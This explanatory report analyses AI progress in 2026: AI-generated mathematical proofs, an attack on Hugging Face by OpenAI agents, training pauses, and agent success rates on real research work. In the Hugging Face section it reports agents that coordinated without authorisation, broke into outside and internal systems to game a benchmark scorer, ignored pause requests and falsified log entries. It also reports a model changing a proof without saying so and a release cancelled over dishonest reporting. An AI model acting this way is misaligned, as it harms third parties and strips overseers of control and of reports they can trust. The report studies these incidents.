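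Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after it heard about their work, and that it used the same broad approach, which almost nobody else was pursuing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* also gives his account of an offer from Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort. Buckmaster says he could have written the paper on the Navier–Stokes result if he credited OpenAI's model, but Alpöge could not have been a co-author. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. He says he is not accusing anyone.

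OpenAI confirms that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, though possible, that its models learned from anonymised records of the pair's sessions. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, that it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an external force, and that it had offered them a joint announcement.

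Many mathematicians objected even without evidence that OpenAI had used the drafts. Understanding AI explains that they consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish first, especially with millions of dollars of computing. If this became normal, researchers would have to keep unfinished work secret.

The dispute also affects what the run shows about AI. If the model had learned the approach from the pair's drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of its ability to choose a promising route. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the approach, so the agents could have found it without the drafts. The agents also obtained an Euler result without an external force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not claimed.

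Peter Woit of Columbia University proposes in *A Modest Proposal* that anyone who uses agents to prove a theorem should explain in detail how they did it, including the prompts, the dates and the training data. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Publishing the prompts would help others judge how much guidance the agents received, but would not settle the question about training data.

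### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two differ, although many readers had assumed that the Lean proof confirmed the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. The resulting Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

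In OpenAI's paper, one lemma controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it requires *m* + 5. In a second case, concerning the fluid's pressure, the paper and the Lean proof use different estimates and different arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers therefore cannot rely on the Lean proof to confirm the paper and should check the paper as they would any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and neither difference is necessarily a mistake.

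Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Their argument concerns a method that would work for all possible texts, and it does not prevent people from checking a particular paper. They found some of their examples with help from GPT-6 Astra.

The Navier–Stokes problem is probably solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen's view matters because Lean cannot confirm that its version of the statement matches the official problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted the result in September, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. At the end of October, mathematicians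 were still trying to follow the written proof.

### OpenAI's later results

OpenAI announced three more results from its models on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction, and mathematicians had previously proved it in up to three dimensions. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the models' output for both so that outside experts could study it.

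The third result concerned another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces between subatomic particles. The problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who at first kept it private. Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October criticized AI companies for keeping details of their results secret and flooding the field with papers that people could barely read.

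On 10 November, the committee announced that it was satisfied with the result. It published about a million lines of Lean code after checking that the code matched the problem, but its members wrote that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, calling the proof a "very important milestone".

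Woit does not think the proof settles even half of the problem. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. He argues that OpenAI has proved only this weak form. The exclusion is explicit, so his objection is serious. But Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the statement with Witten, sits on the committee that approved the result, so not all experts on the problem agree with Woit.

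The committee has since released the full manuscript, after criticism from mathematicians. The other material covers the theory of quarks and a proposed extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this material are highly incomplete. OpenAI had described the extension as a unified completion of the Standard Model, which Woit calls fraudulent because the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of that model. His criticism concerns what the theorems mean for physics, and a Lean proof cannot settle that.

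### A trend or a jump

OpenAI has described the Navier–Stokes result both as a sudden jump and as the product of gradual progress. Its announcement refers to a "step change" in its internal model's performance, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* quotes Bubeck calling the proof a "culmination of the arc" of the past twelve months. The announcement gives no benchmark scores for the model, so outsiders cannot tell how large the step was.

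According to 许, Brown estimates that the mathematics problems AI can solve become ten times harder each year, measured by how long they take a human mathematician. They have progressed from school-level questions that take five seconds to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. This is the same pace as in METR's November update. Based on this trend, Brown had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem around 2028. The result came at least 16 months earlier, which at his rate is a difference in difficulty of a factor of 20 or more.

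That factor is probably too high as a measure of the model's improvement. Nobody knows how long Navier–Stokes would have taken a mathematician, so its place on Brown's scale is a guess. OpenAI also tried six problems at once, and the first of six should be solved sooner than a typical one. Navier–Stokes was also unusually close to a solution. Less than three weeks before OpenAI started, two mathematicians using other AI models had overcome the main obstacle for the Euler equations. A modest improvement in the model could therefore have been enough to turn a nearly successful attempt into a proof.

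AI had also produced a series of lesser results, and Quanta Magazine describes proofs in many areas of mathematics since the start of the summer. Early AI solutions to open problems often resembled existing human work, and Terence Tao compared the technology to a clever student who had memorised everything without deep understanding. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that later solutions were sometimes more impressive. A new result is less surprising after such a series, though Brown and his colleagues knew about the earlier results and were still surprised.

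OpenAI says it had a written proof of Yang–Mills existence by 9 September, four days after the Navier–Stokes proof, as Woit notes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Later results like this do not necessarily mean that the model kept improving, because a single much stronger model can solve many old problems in quick succession and then slow down as it runs out of those within reach.

The Fermat run is even harder to place on a trend. Its model was roughly as strong as one that Anthropic released weeks later, and the run succeeded only after a change of harness. Anthropic has not reported what an older model could do with Prove2Me. If an older model could also have completed the proof with it, the apparent jump in August came mostly from the platform.

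In the three largest projects, agents extended or completed work that people had begun. The Fermat proof followed Wiles, the Navier–Stokes proof drew on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof used methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is far off. If agents proved it within the next year, that would be much stronger evidence of a jump in capability than anything they did in 2026.

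## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the pauses after it

For the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff grouped agents and let them exchange messages. Two months earlier, during a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI agents had formed a group on their own, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents in that group attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled the release of a new model.

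### What the agents did and why

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed outside account of the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in test software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up. About 700 joined the attack, roughly 95% of them running on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

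Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

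None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Agents then broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, after a security alert, and acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack two days later.

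### A shared effort that nobody ordered

The agents kept a common project going for more than three days without human direction. They divided up the work, built shared tools and asked one another for help. One agent sent about 10% of all task assignments on the board during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This suggests that working together helped more here than in the Navier–Stokes run, where Noam Brown credited the multi-agent set-up with a benefit of at most 10%.

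The result is weaker evidence of what a typical agent can do. If 700 agents work independently and each has a 1% chance of making some discovery, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 99.9%, and a message board lets all the others use it. Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a group that shares its discoveries progresses as fast as its most successful members.

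The group never found the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. Agents sometimes got in one another's way or ignored requests to pause, and Wijk and colleagues cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

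Nobody has estimated how long skilled people would need for the same work, so the attack can't be placed on METR's time-horizon scale. It is also unclear whether the attack was a sudden jump. OpenAI traced the first note from one agent to others to a training run on 12 May, and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a run that later proved relevant. It believes the behaviour grew out of training agents to work together. People outside OpenAI saw none of this until July. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

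### Persistence and usefulness

These agents spent days attacking another company instead of quickly reporting that their task was impossible, as the person who assigned it would have wanted. The agents that used the most reasoning effort drove the incident. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in a model that could pursue one objective for a long time. Its earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around those limits. The persistence that makes multi-day runs possible can therefore also make an agent harder to keep to its task.

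Long runs are also hard to supervise if the records are unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found entries that agents had falsified in at least 96 of the records they examined, about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, but a customer who checks an agent's work by reading its log needs the log to be accurate.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped carry out the complicated attack, needed close checking when it summarised the evidence for the investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

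OpenAI ran the July test with weaker safeguards than its products have, so the attack is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would misbehave. In a later test, OpenAI found that the harness and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. Much of the problem may therefore come from how a company sets up a model, and better harnesses could make existing models more useful without increasing their raw ability.

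GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated on METR's tasks in June, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents show that test scores can overstate how useful an agent is to a user. But finding out whether useful capability is growing more slowly than the scores would require repeated measurements of how often agents finish a job and stay within its limits.

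### Two training pauses and a cancelled release

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown on 18 August. The reasons were the attack and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity.

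| What OpenAI held back | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller-scale tests of models and safeguards came first |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | Both resumed, without internet access |
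| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

Models learn much of their skill at long tasks during reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding successful attempts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August pause was only partial because smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave an update on safety preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September.

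The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences, and they found several it had not known about. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it fixed these before training resumed. METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

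Anthropic paused some of its training environments too. Both companies had reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and both have said it would make sense to pace development.

The cancelled release is the clearest evidence of a gap between ability and usefulness. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model appeared to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI held it back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

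GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with less generated text. But according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, and is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Because the comparison is with the September model, it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the cancelled one, but it suggests that honest reporting, one of the two reasons for the cancellation, remained a problem.

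### When released models fall behind internal ones

METR's November edition covers public models, and most other capability trends also rely on models that outsiders can test. The main model in the July attack will never appear in those trends. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first statement described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the model and had since deactivated it. Even Wijk and colleagues could not run it. The Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs also came from internal models.

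A constant delay between training and release has little effect on a forecast of growth. If companies always released models three months after finishing them, the public trend would run three months late but rise at the same rate. The public rate differs only while the delay is changing. Suppose the time horizon of internal models doubles every 3.6 months, and the delay grows from one month to three over six months. The public would see four months of progress in that time, so the doubling time would appear to be 5.4 months. The public trend would return to its old rate once the delay stopped growing, and would appear to speed up if companies then cleared the backlog.

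The delays in 2026 were too short to have much effect on METR's chart. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on 1 October, customers would have had it 47 days before GPT-6.2. At a doubling time of 110 days, the horizon grows by about a third in that time, well within METR's usual error of a factor of two. A company would have to hold back its models for about 110 days to make a twofold difference, and even then a competitor's release could keep the frontier on trend.

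Training pauses also affect internal capability. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped during them, OpenAI's best horizon would have ended up about 15% lower than without them. The real loss was probably smaller because other research continued. However, OpenAI delayed its largest run, staff moved to security work, and new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A fixed monitoring overhead like this would lower the trend line once, without permanently reducing its slope.

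Restricting released models can have a similar effect to delaying them. OpenAI gives only a small group of approved users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so a model's public version could score worse than its internal one. Forecasters therefore need to know which version a tester used as well as when it came out.

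They should also avoid explaining every disappointing result by pointing to a better model that nobody outside the company can see. AI companies benefit when people believe they have such a model. In its August announcement, OpenAI cites "rapid progress in our internal research" but gives no measurements. Tests of internal models by outside evaluators would be much better evidence, as would a record of when each model finished training.

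Later releases can also help show whether progress stalled or companies were merely holding models back. The next releases should fall below the old trend after a real stall, but return to it if models had only been held back. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On OpenAI's own version of the index, thezvi could not tell from the few available points whether Astra was on trend or above it. Neither result is evidence that the pauses caused a lasting slowdown, though we still can't tell from them how far OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of the one it released.

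## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Outsiders cannot test the models that AI companies keep for internal use, but OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff assign. OpenAI's success rates rose sharply between March and October 2026. At both companies, however, the tasks that agents complete reliably are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and the writer Ramez Naam concludes that forecasts based on the chart are badly wrong.

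### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI first published these rates in September, covering January to July. It used an AI agent to classify records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks include a good deal of engineering.

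Unlike METR's test tasks, these are jobs that somebody needed done. But the measurements are less certain, because OpenAI only estimates the human times and an AI judge might accept an agent's false claim of success. Agents sometimes falsify their records, as some did in the July attack. Requiring a known outcome should catch many false claims, but probably also excludes open-ended tasks, where success is hard to establish, so the published rates may be higher than the rates for everything researchers delegate.

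In November, OpenAI published new figures that run to October.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. At success rates between 23% and 35%, the length of task they could handle had therefore more than doubled in seven months, a result that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. But agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and at the pace since March, that failure rate would take about 14 months to halve.

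OpenAI says the November figures cover tasks that agents complete on their own. The September figures also included successes with human help, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the figures do not form one continuous series.

Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs a correction every few hours could meet this definition and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

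### Monitoring is much easier than writing inference code

Success rates depend heavily on the type of work. The introduction to OpenAI's November report gives rates for three types, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news article, gives rates for two more.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
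| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs trained models | 25% |

The high rate for technical questions fits other evidence from OpenAI that does not depend on an AI judge. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

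These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret, because the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose all tasks are either monitoring or inference coding, and agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%.

OpenAI's mix of tasks did change in roughly this way. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, notably in monitoring and technical help, where agents succeed most often. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October, 11 times as much as in May. With so much new use, the mix of work probably changed by October. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come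 from changes in what researchers delegate.

A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the example with two types of work, monitoring's share of the total would have to rise by 43 percentage points to produce the 23-point rise in success that OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks. A changing mix can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate even if the agents have improved. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Sorting tasks by length accounts for the increase in length but not for the shift to higher-level work.

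### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company records to calculate 80% horizons for real work. He gets an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google published its success rates when it released Gemini 4 Argon, in a chart that Naam describes as very similar to OpenAI's. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

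The gap between the two companies is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools, but he mentions no such adjustment for Google. The companies may also give their agents different kinds of work. Both figures are still far below the four hours that METR's chart shows for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate.

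To compare the records with newer models, Naam estimates METR's 80% horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with about every five points. His estimates are 33 times as long as the real horizon for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios imply estimates of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which publishes an index of how much of its research Claude leads but, he says, nothing as detailed as OpenAI's records.

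Naam also criticizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its fast version, by late 2026 agents could complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that agents can complete. The group has since revised its forecasts.

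He accepts that the charts "may be narrowly correct" about success on a benchmark, but he objects to using them to predict when AI will automate AI research, because there is now direct evidence from inside the companies doing that research. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

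If horizons for real work grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean that agents reached each milestone on the chart about five doublings later in real work, or 18 months at METR's recent pace. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year and the chart becomes a poor guide to automation.

### How much of the gap comes from the measurements

Part of the 33-fold gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their human times on people with different levels of expertise. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to about threefold. But ten is the upper end of the range, and OpenAI says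 only that its estimates are the time a human would take, without specifying how well that person knows the work.

The standard of success differs too. A program can score METR's tests, but a researcher may also need the code to be readable and to work with the rest of the system. METR studied this difference before OpenAI published its records. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% (±19 percentage points) of a set of software issues under automatic scoring. METR also checked submissions for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other faults that would keep a project from accepting the code. It counted a submission as complete only if it had none of these faults, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do.

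METR and *AI 2027* both said that real work would be harder than the benchmark, as Naam acknowledges, and he mentions that METR is working on better tests. He uses the company records to estimate how much harder it is, and his estimate is larger than the tenfold difference in human time alone would explain.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. METR's best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, and by late 2026 the best models' horizon at that rate had reached about a working week. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, so the gap is 17-fold, about half as large as at 80%. Applying the full tenfold allowance for human time would reduce it to less than twofold.

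The original *AI 2027* chart was still too fast by a factor of at least eight on METR's own scale, since a working week is about 40 hours and two months of work is more than 330. This comparison doesn't depend on data from OpenAI or Google. The gap is about three doublings, or 11 months at METR's recent pace. Earlier in November, thezvi had argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, based on METR's investigation of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. He was writing about the pace of research and Naam about the length of tasks, so both could be right. Agents might speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks, long before they can take over a project lasting months.

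### The same records at 50% and at 80%

Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends on the success rate he chose. The following calculation, which is neither OpenAI's nor Naam's, shows why. It treats every task in one group as taking three hours and every task in the other as taking six. It also assumes the same kind of curve that METR uses, which is a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length.

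In March, the odds of success were 23 to 77 (0.30) on three-hour tasks and 13 to 87 (0.15) on six-hour tasks, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds. At that rate, the odds would be even on a 54-minute task, which is 1.74 halvings shorter than three hours. An 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, would take two more halvings, to 13 minutes.

In October, the odds of success were 0.85 at three hours and 0.54 at six. Each doubling of task length reduced the odds by 37%, a smaller drop than in March. The odds were even, meaning a 50% success rate, at 2 hours 21 minutes, only a third of a halving below three hours. Because the odds changed less with length, reaching 80% success took three more halvings instead of two, which gives 17 minutes.

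| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | None, because the horizon fell |

The first two rows give some support to the case for rapid growth. At 35%, the horizon's doubling time was almost as short as METR's 3.6 months. At 50%, the horizon grew more slowly, but the gap is within METR's usual error. METR's pace would have taken it to about three and a half hours by October, one and a half times the calculated value. The 80% row favours the sceptical view, since the horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, while METR's pace would have nearly quadrupled it.

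Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. In OpenAI's figures, it was a quarter in March and an eighth in October.

Uneven progress across types of work could have caused the change. If agents became much better at monitoring but barely improved at inference coding, they would succeed at more long tasks, but coding failures would still keep their success rate on short tasks below 80%. The 17-minute horizon would then be an average that describes few researchers' experience, because those who delegate only monitoring would already see close to 80% success overall, while those who delegate inference code would see far less on most tasks.

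Which row matters also depends on how serious a failure would be. If a researcher can check results quickly, an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful, because the researcher can discard a bad result and try again. If attempts were independent, a 46% chance of success would rise to 71% after two tries and 84% after three. The real gain is smaller because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Retrying helps little if a failure is hard to notice or has already damaged a training run. In those cases, the 80% horizon, or even a 99% horizon, is more relevant.

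### Why the 80% result is fragile

Neither of OpenAI's two groups of tasks had a success rate above 46%, so the 80% horizon for October comes from extending a line down to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. A small error in either rate can therefore change the estimate a lot. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, the line would be steeper. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2 hours 21 minutes to 2 hours 33 minutes, but the 80% horizon would rise from 17 minutes to 38. The doubling time of the 80% horizon since March would then be under five months, and the sceptical result would disappear even though agents had done worse on the longer tasks.

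The lines cross at about eight minutes, which would mean that agents in October were worse than those in March at tasks shorter than that. This is why the 90% horizon falls in the table. Models released over the summer are unlikely to have lost the ability to do five-minute jobs. More likely, either the mix of short tasks changed or success does not follow a straight line over such a wide range of task lengths.

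Impossible tasks also have a larger effect at 80%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that never makes a mistake succeeds at only 90%. Removing that tenth from both months' data would raise the 80% horizon from 13 to 16 minutes in March and from 17 to 28 minutes in October. The doubling time would fall from 19 months to about nine. Naam made a similar adjustment and reports that the uncertainty about it does not change his overall conclusions much. A nine-month doubling time would support him, because it is still two and a half times METR's, but it would mean fairly steady growth rather than near-stagnation.

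Errors in the estimated task lengths can also distort the results. The two-to-four-hour group may include some tasks that would take 30 minutes and others that would take ten hours. Success then appears to depend less on length than it does, which flattens the line and lowers the 80% horizon. Errors of the same size in both months would not explain why the line became flatter, but the errors could have grown as researchers delegated less familiar kinds of work.

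The choice of three and six hours as typical task lengths matters less. Changing both by the same percentage changes every horizon in the table by that percentage and doesn't affect the doubling times. The doubling times would change only if tasks within a group became longer or shorter between March and October.

The 50% result is firmer because it needs less extrapolation and agrees with the direct comparison between the groups. Long tasks at OpenAI became much more manageable in 2026. The size of the improvement fits steady exponential growth, but two dates are too few to tell an exponential from a straight line. Naam has the better evidence on the size of the gap, since records from two companies show that agents work reliably on tasks that take minutes instead of hours. His claim about growth at 80% is plausible but much less certain. METR's 80% horizon grew quickly in early 2026, so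 reliability can improve fast on at least some kinds of task.

Success rates for short tasks would test the claim directly. The lines in this calculation imply that success on 15-minute tasks rose only from 78% in March to 82% in October. A rise to 90% would mean the 80% horizon had grown much faster than the 17-minute figure suggests. OpenAI could also rule out a changing mix of tasks by running each new model on a fixed sample of tasks from March, with the original files and tools restored.

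## Whether AI is speeding up AI development

Agents that fail at half the tasks researchers give them can still speed up research if their successes save more time than their failures waste. If the faster research then produces better agents, which speed up research further, progress compounds in the strict sense. METR found evidence of this inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. But a simple model shows that AI can make research much faster without causing growth that accelerates by itself.

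### When the loop sustains itself

Research effort is the amount of work that people, computers and AI together do in a month. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability multiplies this effort by *s*, because better AI does more of the work. Each doubling also takes *d* times as much work as the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The time a doubling takes is the work divided by the effort, so

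next doubling time = last doubling time × *d* / *s*

Growth accelerates by itself if *s* is greater than *d*. If the two are equal, the doubling time stays constant, and if *s* is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| Effort multiplied by (*s*) | Work multiplied by (*d*) | Successive doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 12, 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months |

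In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 72 months. Capability would therefore become infinite within six years, so the model must break down before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), a mathematical paper, argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the generation time, the time taken to go once around the loop, to fall rapidly towards zero. If training a model and putting it to work always takes at least a few weeks, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

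In the second row, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but AI can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose that hiring and new computers also raise research effort by 25% a year. Without AI, the doubling time would settle at about 22 months, the time effort would take to grow by a factor of 1.5. If AI also multiplied effort by 1.2 per doubling, the doubling time would settle at 12 months. Progress would then be steady at 1.8 times its speed without AI, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding people and computers.

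A company that doubles its pace therefore may or may not meet the condition. Finding out would require knowing whether the pace keeps rising as AI improves, or estimating *s* and *d* directly.

### Code, surveys and Anthropic's own index

Much of the early evidence concerned how much AI helped individual workers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagreed.

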